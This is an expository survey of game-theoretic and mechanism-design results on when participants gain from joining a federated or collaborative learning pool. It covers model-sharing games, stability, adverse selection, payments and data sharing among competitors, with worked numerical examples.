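In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) assume that each participant i wants to estimate her own mean, θ_i. These means vary across participants with variance τ², and participant i already has n_i measurements with noise variance σ². (In the paper, μ_e is the noise variance and σ² is the variance between means.) Because she already has this data, individual rationality requires only that her error be no higher than σ²/n_i, the error she would have working alone.

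In the simplest arrangement, everyone uses the average of all N measurements as a common model. Participant j's expected squared error is then

σ²/N + τ² × [Σ_{i≠j} n_i² + (N − n_j)²]/N².

The first term is the noise left after averaging N measurements, and the second is the bias. The common average is off by the sum of (n_i/N)(θ_i − θ_j) over the other participants. The other participants' means vary independently, which produces the sum of squares, and θ_j appears in every difference, which produces (N − n_j)².

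If m participants have n measurements each, the formula simplifies to

(1/m) × σ²/n + (1 − 1/m) × τ².

This is a weighted average of the error a participant has alone, σ²/n, and the variance between participants, τ². The weight on τ² grows with the size of the group. Sharing therefore helps when τ² is below σ²/n, or equivalently when n is below σ²/τ². Donahue and Kleinberg's examples use σ² = 10 and τ² = 1, so the threshold is ten measurements per participant.

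| Measurements each | Error alone | Two share a model | Three share a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

With unequal amounts of data, a participant above the threshold can still gain. The formula implies that two participants who share a model either both gain or both lose, and that they gain when 2n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) is below the threshold. Suppose participants a and b have 5 measurements each and participant c has 25. If b and c share a model, b's error falls from 2 to 1.72 and c's from 0.4 to 0.39. If a joins them, c's error rises to 0.41, which is higher than its error alone, so the group of three violates individual rationality for c, although a and b both do better in it than alone.

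These errors are averages over the means that participants might have, and Donahue and Kleinberg point out that a participant with an unusual mean can do much worse. In a very large pool of participants with 5 measurements each, the average error is 1, compared with 2 for a participant working alone. But a participant whose mean is 2 away from the population's has an error of 4. If the means are normally distributed, about 16 per cent of participants are worse off in the pool than alone. A hospital would therefore join this pool if it didn't know how unusual its patients were, but would refuse if it knew they were very unusual.

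A similar trade-off applies to more complex models. *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (2026) studies participants who use predictions to make decisions, and proves upper limits on the error of a local model and of a shared one. The shared model has the better guarantee when the benefit of the larger sample exceeds a penalty for how far a participant's goals differ from the group's. Because the theorem compares only upper limits, a participant can't use it to determine which model will work better for her.

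### Leaving alone and leaving together

If participants can also form smaller groups, a designer may need a stronger requirement than individual rationality. Donahue and Kleinberg use two such requirements from the theory of coalitions.

- **Individual stability.** No participant would do better by leaving to work alone, or by moving to another group that her arrival would not harm.
- **Core stability.** No set of participants could all do better by forming a group of their own.

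Both definitions imply individual rationality, because a participant can always leave by herself. But an arrangement of a, b and c can be individually rational without being stable. If b and c share a model and a works alone, nobody does worse than she would alone. However, b would rather share with a, which would lower b's error from 1.72 to 1.5 and a's from 2 to 1.5. Under either definition, the only stable arrangement is for a and b to share while c works alone.

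When everyone is in one group, a participant who leaves has no other group to join, so individual stability and individual rationality coincide. Core stability is still stronger. Donahue and Kleinberg show this with an example in which three small participants have 30 measurements each and a large one has 300. A common model would harm all four, so each participant instead uses a weighted average of the common model and her own, with the weight that minimizes her error.

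| Arrangement | Error of each small participant | Error of the large participant |
|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 0.333 | 0.0333 |
| All four use the common model | 1.481 | 0.0966 |
| All four mix it with their own | 0.280 | 0.0326 |
| The three small ones do this without the large one | 0.278 | 0.0333 |
| All four choose a separate weight for each participant | 0.269 | 0.0326 |

(The paper prints the last figure as 0.0325, but its formulas give the same error as in the third row.)

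When all four participants mix the common model with their own, each does better than alone, so individual rationality holds. But the three small participants would do even better if they left together. The large participant supplies 77 per cent of the data, so the common model mostly reflects that participant's mean. The common model's bias adds 1.46 to a small participant's squared error, compared with 0.67 for a model built by the three small participants. But they would gain only 0.002 each by leaving, so even a modest cost of setting up their own group would keep them in.

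Games of this kind are not guaranteed to have a stable arrangement. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that an individually stable arrangement always exists when everyone in a group must use its common model and participants' datasets come in only two sizes. They also give a fast way to find one, though it may not be core stable.

### Grouping participants to minimize total error

When collection costs differed, the plan with the lowest social penalty could leave the participant with the lowest costs worse off than if she worked alone. *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) shows that individual and group interests are better aligned when participants' data differ. Donahue and Kleinberg add up the participants' errors, weighting each by that participant's number of measurements. A participant who works alone would gain by joining a group exactly when her joining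 lowers this total.

The best grouping of participants therefore always satisfies individual rationality. If somebody in it would do better alone, her departure would lower the total, so the grouping wouldn't be the best. To find the best grouping, the designer starts with everyone alone and adds participants to a single group in order of size, smallest first, until the next one would be worse off by joining. In the earlier example, this puts a and b together and leaves c out.

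The grouping with the lowest total error is not always stable, because some participants may prefer a different group. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that any stable grouping has at most nine times that error.

### Personalised models

A participant who can mix the common model with her own can always ignore the common one, so she never expects to do worse than she would alone. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that she does best by giving the common model at least some weight. For three participants with 25 measurements each, mixing gives an error of 0.32, compared with 0.4 alone and 0.8 with a common model.

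Choosing a separate weight for each participant also restores core stability. Anyone who would prefer a smaller group can give the people outside it a weight of zero, so no smaller group can offer her more than the full one does. In the four-participant example, a small participant does best by giving about 81 per cent of the weight to her own average, 7.5 per cent to the large participant's and 6 per cent to each of the other small ones'. The large participant has ten times as much data as a small one but gets only slightly more weight, because extra measurements of her mean don't bring it closer to anybody else's. When participants can only mix in the common model, the large participant gets ten times as much weight as each of the other small ones.

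These guarantees assume that participants know the ratio of σ² to τ² well enough to choose good weights. They also hold only on average over the possible means. In the very large pool where 16 per cent of participants were worse off than working alone, the best personal weights would still leave about 5 per cent worse off.

Some theoretical models implicitly assume personalisation. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* assumes that a difference between two participants makes their data less useful to each other but never harmful. Under its assumptions, the paper proves that the plan with the highest total utility is individually rational, partly by showing that each participant ends up with at least as much useful data as she would collect alone. This result does not apply when a server gives everyone the same trained model.

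Participants might also refuse to help those who can't help them. *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which all data come from the same population, but each participant's dataset contains the next smaller one. The participant with the most data gains nothing from the others and leaves. The participant with the second most could have learned only from her, so he leaves too, and so on until everyone works alone. They leave only if they require a strict gain. Under the usual weak form of individual rationality, the participant with the most data would be content to stay.

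To find groups whose members all have a reason to stay, Cui and colleagues draw an arrow to each participant from everyone she needs for her best possible model. Two members of a group need not help each other directly. If participant 1 needs 2, 2 needs 3 and 3 needs 1, the three form a stable group, and the departure of any one would break it up. The procedure removes such groups and repeats the search among the remaining participants. Someone who needs others but has nothing to offer them may end up alone, even though they could send her a copy of the model with almost no effort.

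### A limit on how unequal the errors can be

Individual rationality also limits how badly a common model can serve participants with little data. If two participants work alone and one has five times as much data, her error is a fifth of the other's. Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, call this proportionality. They prove that in any individually rational group with a common model, the participant with less data has at most the error that proportionality implies:

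error of the smaller ≤ (n_larger/n_smaller) × error of the larger.

The table shows their example of a participant with 6 measurements who shares a model with a participant who has more, again with σ² = 10 and τ² = 1.

| Larger participant's measurements | Smaller one's error (alone) | Larger one's error (alone) | Ratio of shared errors | Ratio of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.57 (1.67) | 0.491 (0.5) | 3.19 | 3.33 |
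| 30 | 1.67 (1.67) | 0.333 (0.333) | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 1.73 (1.67) | 0.251 (0.25) | 6.89 | 6.67 |

When the larger participant has 40 measurements, the ratio of the errors exceeds the ratio of the data, but both participants would do better alone. In larger groups too, the larger participant has a reason to leave whenever the bound fails. The bound always holds in groups where everyone chooses separate weights.

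Whether this is fair depends on why one participant has less data. A hospital with few resources might have a good claim to the same accuracy as a rich one, but the bound would still allow its error to be many times higher.

### What happens with trained models

Experiments with neural networks confirm that a shared model can be much worse than local training, although the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers divide the data. Philippenko, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients*, compared several methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Local training reached an average test accuracy of 59.0 per cent, federated averaging 30.8 per cent and the paper's adaptive method 64.2 per cent. (The text of the paper gives 58.5, 28.9 and 63.9 per cent, which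 differ slightly from its own table.)

The researchers split 20 participants into two groups whose photographs had no categories in common. This was a severe test for a shared model, which had to recognize all ten categories, while a local model only had to recognize those in its own group. All methods used the same small network, without tuning, and the results are averages over three runs.

The averages don't show how many participants were worse off, but the standard deviation of accuracy was 28 percentage points for the shared model and only 5 for local training. This pattern would arise if the shared model worked about as well as local training for one group and failed almost completely for the other.

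Philippenko and colleagues also used two medical datasets that were already divided among different centers.

| Dataset | Participants | Local training | Federated averaging | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, split by category | 20 | 59.0 | 30.8 | 64.2 |
| Handwritten digits, split by category | 20 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 99.2 |
| Heart disease | 4 | 82.1 | 75.2 | 82.3 |
| Medical scans | 3 | 97.3 | 91.5 | 97.2 |

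On both medical datasets, the shared model was 6 to 7 points worse than local training. The adaptive method avoided this loss but brought almost no gain, so these centers had little reason either to join or to stay out.

The adaptive method lets each participant choose whom to learn from at every stage of training. She compares the change to her model computed from her own data with the change computed from another participant's data. If the two differ too much relative to the size of her own change, she ignores the other participant. Early in training, most data push a model in roughly the same direction, so she can learn from many others. As her model fits her own data better, her own changes shrink, so she learns from fewer participants and may end up training alone.

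### Counting who gains

To check individual rationality, a designer needs to know each participant's gain, because an average can hide large losses. *Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning* (2022) measures the fraction of participants for whom the shared model meets a requirement, such as beating a model trained on their own data. The paper's training method gives participants different weights to raise this fraction.

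*CYCle* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) also requires that collaboration harm no participant. Earlier work often measured fairness by the correlation between participants' accuracies with and without collaboration, but *CYCle* points out that this ignores losses. If three participants have accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 per cent alone and 50, 60 and 70 per cent together, the correlation is perfect although everyone has lost 10 points. The paper instead measures the average gain and how much gains differ between participants. These measures can still miss a loss, since gains of 10, 10 and −2 points average 6, so a designer should also report the smallest gain.

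Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, simulated participants who could refuse the shared model. In each round, a participant tested it on data she had set aside. She accepted it if it beat her current local model; otherwise, she kept her own model and sent no update. With standard federated averaging on three image datasets, average participation was between 1 and 11 per cent. The first shared model was a poor average of very different local ones, so most participants rejected it, which left the server with fewer new updates to improve it.

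The paper's own method kept participation at 51 to 54 per cent. Each participant estimates how accurate the shared model would be for her if the server gave her update more or less weight. The server then looks for weights that satisfy as many participants as possible. On CIFAR-10, the method raised the shared model's accuracy from 17 to 67 per cent. Federated averaging reached 48 per cent when everyone had to take part in the first five rounds, so much of the original problem lay in those early rounds.

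The server picks at random from several sets of weights, and using five sets instead of one raised participation on CIFAR-10 from 29 to 53 per cent. Yashwanth and colleagues attribute this to participants' accuracy curves, which they assume are concave, so that extra weight helps less and less. The improvement probably has some other cause, such as how the method searches for weights, because with a concave curve a participant does at least as well with the average of the random weights as she does on average across them. The server could therefore have chosen that average directly.

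### Estimating the benchmark in practice

These participation rates don't measure how many people would do worse with a shared model than working alone. Yashwanth and colleagues' participants compare the shared model with their current local model, which may already have learned from others in earlier rounds. A participant can reject an update that would make her current model worse and still be far better off than if she had never joined. Early in training, she may accept a shared model that beats her unfinished local one but is worse than the model she could eventually have trained alone.

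A direct test is to train a separate model on each participant's own data and compare it with the shared model on data that neither has used. Testing on the training data can give the wrong answer. In Philippenko and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, local models scored 75.2 per cent on their training data and the adaptive method scored 69.9 per cent, but the adaptive method did better on new photographs. The local models had begun to overfit, learning details of their own data that did not carry over to new cases. A participant who stopped training earlier might have done better alone than the reported 59.0 per cent, so the experiment may set the benchmark for working alone too low.

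Small test sets also add uncertainty. If a hospital tests a model on 100 patients and it is right for 80, the accuracy estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The hospital could not detect a difference as small as the one between local training and the adaptive method on the heart disease data. Setting aside more patients would make the test more precise but leave fewer for training.

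The server usually can't run the comparison itself because it doesn't have the participants' data. In Yashwanth and colleagues' method, the server relies on participants' reports of their accuracy and the lowest accuracy they would accept, and the method assumes that these reports are honest.

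## When the outside option is hidden or depends on what the others do

Most of the guarantees above hold only if the designer knows each participant's standalone penalty and that penalty doesn't depend on what the others do. But a hospital may know far more than the designer about the quality of its own data. If the server has to ask participants how well they would do alone, they have a reason to exaggerate, because someone with a good alternative can demand more from the pool. The penalty can also depend on the other participants, since a firm that works alone can lose customers when its rivals share data.

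### Adverse selection

In 1970 George Akerlof described how hidden quality can destroy a market. Buyers of used cars can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a price based on average quality. Owners of the best cars won't sell at that price. Once they withdraw, the average car is worse, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw. Economists call this adverse selection. They call it unravelling when it continues until only the worst cars are left, or none.

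*Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same thing can happen to a data pool. The participants all want a model that works on the same target population, but each draws data from a source that differs somewhat from that population, for instance because a hospital's scanner is old. The quality of a source depends on the largest gap, over all the models under consideration, between a model's error on that source and its error on the target population. Each participant knows the gap for her own source, but the designer doesn't.

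Let b_i be the amount that this gap adds to participant i's penalty. In one version of the model, with σ² = 100 and c = 0.01, her penalty from working alone with n points is

100/(n + 1) + b_i + 0.01n.

Collecting more data from the same source doesn't reduce b_i, so each participant working alone would collect 99 points, and participant i's penalty would be 1.99 + b_i. In a pool, the average gap, weighted by contributions, replaces b_i. The formula gives an upper bound on the error, so it adds up gaps that might partly cancel in reality.

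### The plan when quality is known

If the designer knows every gap, she can look for the plan that minimizes the social penalty while leaving nobody worse off than working alone. Capitaine and colleagues prove that everyone joins under this plan, but only the participants with the best data contribute. Each contributor collects as much data as she will accept, except possibly the last, who supplies whatever is still missing. The table shows the plan for four participants.

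| Participant | Gap b_i | Standalone penalty | Points under the plan | Penalty under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.09 | 144 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.19 | 45 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.29 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.39 | 0 | 0.65 |

The shared model has an error of 0.65. Participant 1's penalty would be 2.09 if she worked alone, so she accepts collection costs of up to 1.44, enough to collect 144 points. If her data were even better, that penalty would be lower and she would accept less work. A contributor can therefore reduce her workload by claiming that her data are better than they are.

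### How the pool collapses

Suppose the designer asks participants for their gaps and applies the plan to their answers. To simplify the analysis, Capitaine and colleagues assume that the plan takes every contributor to her limit, so that an honest group of contributors would do exactly as well as alone. Let u_i be the amount by which participant i understates her gap, and ū the average understatement, weighted by contributions. Her penalty is then

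P_i − (u_i − ū).

Understating her own gap saves her work, while the others' understatements leave her with a worse model than the designer expected.

Suppose all four participants claim a gap of 0.1 and the designer asks each for the same amount, up to the limit that these claims imply. Everyone's penalty is then 1.99 plus the true average gap of 0.25, or 2.24. Participants 1 and 2 would do better alone, so they leave. The remaining two have an average gap of 0.35, which raises their penalty to 2.34, so participant 3 leaves too and only participant 4, who has the worst data, remains.

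Capitaine and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium where participants don't randomize, the pool is either empty or contains only this participant.

1. A contributor who understates her gap by less than the average does worse than alone and leaves. In equilibrium, no contributor can be below the average, so all of them understate by the same amount.
2. Each contributor would gain by understating a little more, so they all end up claiming the smallest gap that the rules allow.
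3. Contributors who make the same claim and understate by the same amount must have equally good data. The model assumes that no two participants do, so there is only one contributor.
4. If the pool had other members, the designer would want more data than one participant collects alone and would ask a second member to contribute. The pool therefore has only one member.
5. If that member didn't have the worst data, the participant who does would gain by joining her and claiming the smallest gap.

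An empty pool is also an equilibrium, because anyone who joined it would get back a model trained only on her own data.

This collapse depends on a plan that leaves contributors no better off than working alone. Suppose the designer instead ignores quality and asks each of the four participants for about 50 points. Everyone's penalty is then 1.25, far below even participant 1's standalone penalty, so all four stay. The social penalty is 4.99, only 11 per cent above the 4.49 under the plan with known quality.

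Equal division fails when quality differs more. If the gaps were 1, 2, 3 and 4, participant 1 would have a penalty of 3.50 in the pool and 2.99 alone, so she would leave. If the other three then divided the work in the best way for three, participant 2 would have a penalty of 4.15 in the pool and 3.99 alone, so she would leave too. Adverse selection would stop there, with half the pool left, because participants 3 and 4 would each have a penalty of 4.91 together, while participant 3 would have 4.99 alone.

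### Paying for quality

If payments are possible, Capitaine and colleagues propose using the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. It pays each participant the amount by which her presence lowers the others' penalties, or charges her the difference if her presence raises them.

With payments, the designer can have participant 1 collect all 199 points that the group of four should have. The other three then have a combined penalty of 1.80. Without her, their lowest possible combined penalty would be 4.05, so she receives the difference of 2.25, which reduces her own penalty to 0.34. The others pay about 0.04 each, because each one's presence leads the designer to ask for slightly more data than the rest of the group would want. Someone outside the pool has to supply the remaining 2.15.

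A designer without money can't reproduce these payments. She can make a participant worse off by giving them a less accurate model, but she has nothing better to offer than the full model. Capitaine and colleagues prove that VCG always requires a positive payment to at least one participant.

The designer also has to measure the model's true quality before making payments. The usual proof that honesty is best under VCG assumes that one person's private information doesn't affect how much the others benefit from a plan. Here it does, because participant 1's gap enters everyone's error. If payments were based on reports alone, participant 1 could claim a gap of 0 instead of 0.1. She would collect the same 199 points and receive an extra 0.3 for an improvement that the others never got.

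Another approach with payments is to charge for the result. *Incentivizing Data Collaboration* derives the best mechanism for a platform that values both accuracy and revenue. A participant receives the shared estimate only if the data quality she reports exceeds a threshold set for her, and the price depends on how relevant the others' data are to her. When participants can work to improve their data, each has more reason to do so when the others work harder.

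### Testing quality

Without payments, the designer can test participants' data instead of relying on their reports. In what Capitaine and colleagues call probabilistic verification, each participant first submits a small sample. The designer compares it with some data from the target population to estimate the participant's gap, then calculates how much more data to ask her for.

A designer who underestimates the quality of a participant's data would ask her for too much, and she might leave. To prevent this, the designer computes each participant's share as if her data were somewhat better than measured and everyone else's somewhat worse. With five contributors and a margin of error of 0.05, this reduces each request by 8 data points. Capitaine and colleagues prove that full participation is then an equilibrium with high probability. Participants don't need to know the quality of their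 own data.

The method has several requirements. The designer needs data from the target population, which may be exactly what the participants lack. The initial sample also has to be small enough that nobody would stay out to avoid collecting it, which limits it to

99 − (largest gap − smallest gap)/0.01

points in the example. With gaps between 0.1 and 0.4, the designer can ask for up to 69 points. With gaps between 1 and 4, the limit is negative, so the guarantee doesn't apply to groups whose quality differs that much. The initial sample must also be typical of a participant's source. A hospital that sent carefully checked records for the test and careless ones afterwards would defeat it. And everyone staying out remains an equilibrium, so participants still have to expect one another to join.

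### When collection costs are private

A participant with low collection costs has a good outside option, but she may gain by hiding it. In the earlier example of accuracy shaping in a very large pool, the designer knew everyone's costs. A participant who paid 0.001 per point contributed 300 points and had a utility of 0.65, while one who paid 0.008 contributed 75 points for the same model and had a utility of 0.35. If the designer doesn't know the costs, the low-cost participant can claim to be a high-cost one, contribute 75 points for the same model, and raise her utility to 0.875.

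To keep her honest, the designer must make the low-cost option at least as attractive to her as the high-cost one. This leaves her with a gain that economists call an information rent. The designer can reduce this rent by making the high-cost option worse, as the table shows. High-cost participants have a utility of 0.35 in every row.

| Points from a high-cost participant | Accuracy she receives | Points from a low-cost participant | Utility of a low-cost participant |
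|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.69 | 300 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 0.83 | 180 | 0.77 |
| 75 | 0.95 | 75 | 0.875 |

In the first row nobody earns a rent, but high-cost participants get an inferior model even though a copy of the best one would cost nothing. Each additional point from a high-cost participant means 7 fewer from a low-cost one. A designer who wants as much data as possible will therefore choose the first row unless high-cost participants outnumber low-cost ones by more than seven to one. Above that ratio, she collects the most data by asking everyone for 75 points and letting some participants earn a rent.

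In *Paid with Models*, Wang and colleagues solve this problem for any number of cost levels. The designer knows how common each level is but not each participant's level. Under the best contract, participants with lower costs contribute at least as much as those with higher costs and receive at least as good a reward. Those with the lowest cost get the full model, and those with the highest cost do exactly as well as they would alone. Because the designer doesn't know how many low-cost participants there will be, she can't promise a fixed accuracy. She instead promises rewards that rise and fall with the quality of the final model, so individual rationality holds only on average.

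In one of the paper's numerical examples, a perfect model is worth 100 and data cost either 0.02 or 0.01 per unit. Working alone, high-cost participants would collect about 716 units and get a model worth 69.6, while low-cost participants would collect about 1,149 units and get a model worth 75.6. Under the contract, both contribute more and get better models. Private information about costs reduces accuracy most when the group is small and the two cost levels are about equally common. As in the table above, the designer has more reason to offer everyone a single option as high-cost participants become more common, and low-cost participants then earn a rent.

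Wang and colleagues also argue that small participants can gain from a pool dominated by large ones. In their example, a participant whose cost per unit is 500 times the lowest contributes 104.3 units and gets a model worth 52.2, which she would not have built alone. But her units cost 0.5 each, or 52.15 in total, so she gains essentially nothing, as the theory predicts for the participant with the highest cost.

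The one-for-one exchange of Hakim and colleagues avoids the problem of hidden costs, because the designer doesn't need to ask about them.

### What happens to those who stay out

If participants compete, a pool can still affect those who stay out of it. Suppose three similar firms can share data in a pool open to anyone. Sharing makes their products better but also more alike, which lowers prices.

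| Situation | Profit of a firm that shares | Profit of a firm that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | – | 10 |
| Two firms share | 11 | 5 |
| All three share | 8 | – |

Two firms have a reason to start a pool, because each would earn 11 instead of 10. The third would then earn 5 outside the pool and 8 inside, so it joins. All three end up with 8, which is 3 more than a firm would earn by staying out while the others share, so the pool is individually rational by that measure. But each firm earns 2 less than it would if the pool didn't exist.

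The stricter test can also be whether a participant would rather join than stay out. In the earlier example with 25 participants, suppose 24 of them publish their pooled result. The participant who stays out can then free-ride, with a penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.4 as a member and 2 if there were no pool, so publication makes the pool fail this test.

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Philippe Jehiel, Benny Moldovanu and Ennio Stacchetti, 1996) analyzes how a seller can exploit this kind of dependence. A country that doesn't buy a weapon still cares a great deal which of its neighbors does. If a country refuses to take part, the seller can threaten to supply the neighbor it fears most. The seller can therefore collect payments even from countries that receive nothing, and sometimes it earns the most by keeping the weapon. Countries are free to refuse, but the seller chooses what happens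 if they do. The organizer of a data pool has similar power if she can decide who receives the data when someone refuses.

### When competitors agree to share

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, derive such payoffs from a standard market model. In one of their examples, a few taxi companies in a city use data on past trips to schedule drivers more cheaply. A company that shares its data lowers its rivals' costs as well as its own, and then has to compete against those rivals.

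They first consider two firms that either share everything or nothing, and that agree only if both expect higher profits. Let γ measure how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones, and let x be the rival's share of the combined data. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and the part of their costs that data can reduce falls in proportion to 1/n, a firm gains from sharing when

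(2 − γ)x² > γ(1 − 2x).

A firm therefore shares only with a rival that has enough data. With γ = 0.5, the rival must hold at least 33 per cent of the total, and with identical products 41 per cent. Price competition is fiercer and raises the threshold. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is 47 per cent when firms compete on price and 40 per cent when they choose quantities. Harder learning tasks make firms more willing to share, because extra data remain useful for longer, but this effect can be small. If costs fall with 1/√n instead, the threshold for identical products drops from 41 to 40 per cent.

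Some deals that fail under this rule can succeed if firms can share only part of their data. A firm with 200 data points would refuse to share everything with a rival that sells an identical product and has 100 points. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the rival shares all its data, the larger firm shares about 13 per cent of its own in return, and both gain.

With more than two firms, the terms a firm faces if it refuses to share become important. Suppose three firms sell identical products. Firm 1 has 200 data points and the other two have 100 each. The table gives their profits, in thousandths, if the price is 1 minus total output and each unit costs 0.5 + 5/n to produce.

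| Situation | Firm 1 | Firms 2 and 3 (each) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 17.2 | 11.3 |
| Firms 2 and 3 share | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| All three share | 14.9 | 14.9 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov compare two kinds of treaty. If the pool needs everyone's consent, firm 1 vetoes it and keeps its 17.2. (The paper's printed condition for this case is correct only when the products are identical, as they are in the example.) If the others can go ahead without firm 1, it joins, because 14.9 is better than 14.1. The organizer could charge firm 1 a fee of up to 0.75 to join, although the pool has already cost it 2.4. In general, a firm wants to join any pool that has at least as much data as it does, so the members at equilibrium are all the firms below a certain size.

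Firm 1's outside option thus depends on what it believes the others will do. Tsoy and Konstantinov give an example with three firms of very different sizes. The largest would rather work alone than share with the second, but it might share anyway for fear that the second would otherwise team up with the third. This fear is unfounded, because the second firm would rather work alone than help the third. If the benchmark were the worst the others could do, the largest firm would count as better off in a pool it has no good reason to join.

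### Sharing that leaves market positions unchanged

A designer can also meet the stricter benchmark, under which no firm does worse than it would in a market where nobody shares. In their model of firms that compete on precision, Colin-Mourre and colleagues propose giving all the data only to the firm that started with the most, and giving the other just enough to improve by the same proportion. In the earlier example, two firms had precisions of 0.8 and 0.4, and pooling everything raised both to 0.85 but cut the larger firm's profit. Under the proposal, the larger firm still reaches 0.85, but the smaller one reaches only 0.425. Market shares stay at two thirds and one third, and both profits rise by about 6 per cent.

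This rule also satisfies the other benchmark, because in the model a firm that stays out while its rivals improve loses customers and does even worse than if nobody shared. But the smaller firm's model stays far less precise than it could be, and total profit is 0.71, compared with 0.85 under full sharing.

Firms might hide some of their data to keep their rivals weak. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that no firm gains by doing so if each additional data point raises precision by less than the one before. They tested the rule on 20,000 hotel booking records from Expedia, divided among two to ten simulated firms. Profits rose by 8 to 68 per cent, with the largest gains when the prediction task was hard and the firms were similar in size. The precision curves didn't fully satisfy the theorem's condition, but a firm that hid data alone could gain no more than 0.04 per cent. When two firms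 hid data at once, the largest gain was 1.4 per cent. The rule assumes that the data firms hand over are real.

### Honesty among competitors

Fabrication is a greater danger among rivals. A hospital that invents data usually wants to avoid the work of collecting them, but a firm may also want to damage its competitors' models. Suppose 25 firms each submit 20 points and receive the average of all 500. If one firm adds 50 to each of its points, the average shifts by 2 and the other firms' error rises from 0.2 to 4.2. The firm that fabricated loses nothing, because it can subtract 2 from the average it receives.

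In 2023 Florian Dorner and colleagues studied this temptation in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*. They considered estimating a mean and training a model over many rounds. For a natural class of manipulations, they proved that rational competitors distort what they send so strongly that nobody learns anything useful from the others. They also designed mechanisms that make honesty worthwhile and give results comparable to full cooperation.

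A fine of the kind used in data markets can deter firms from distorting their data. If a firm in the example shifts its data by x, it raises its rivals' squared error by x²/625. A fine proportional to the squared difference between its average and the others' also grows with x², so a high enough rate outweighs the value of harming rivals for distortions of every size. A designer who underestimates how much the firms gain from each other's errors will set the rate too low, and firms will then gain more from larger distortions than from small ones.

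### Releasing results in order

Researchers compete to publish first, so a pool that gives everyone the same result at the same time may reward only one of them. In *How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration Among Competing Parties*, Azar, Goldwasser and Park (2016) propose releasing results in stages. Participants take turns receiving and publishing a result, each more accurate than the last. A participant's reward is her result's improvement over the previous publication, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with time.

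The order in which participants publish can determine whether collaboration is possible. Suppose three laboratories could together improve on the best published result by 10 units, and rewards shrink by 10 per cent at each stage, including the first. Working alone, laboratories A and B could each earn 3 and C could earn 2. If A publishes first, it needs an improvement of 3/0.9 = 3.33 to do as well as it would alone. B then needs 3/0.81 = 3.70 and C needs 2/0.729 = 2.74. The total is 9.78, so 10 units are enough for all three. If C went first and A and B followed, they would need 10.04 in total, which is more than the 10 available.

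Laboratories can also learn from each other's publications, which makes the right order harder to find. A laboratory might combine an earlier paper with its own data and publish more than the mechanism gave it, leaving less for later laboratories. Azar and colleagues prove that deciding whether an acceptable arrangement exists is then NP-hard in general. They give a fast algorithm for cases that include a known limit on how much anyone can learn from each publication. They also show how the laboratories can use cryptography to compute and release the results without a trusted mediator.

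The last laboratory receives the best result that the pooled data allow, so the mechanism delays that result but does not make it less accurate. Azar and colleagues argue that the delay is worthwhile if the laboratories would otherwise not share. They assume that participants submit honest data, which is plausible where others can replicate the experiments. They also compute each laboratory's outside option from its own data alone. If A and B went ahead without C and published first, C's own result might no longer improve on theirs, and C would then accept a much smaller reward than 2.
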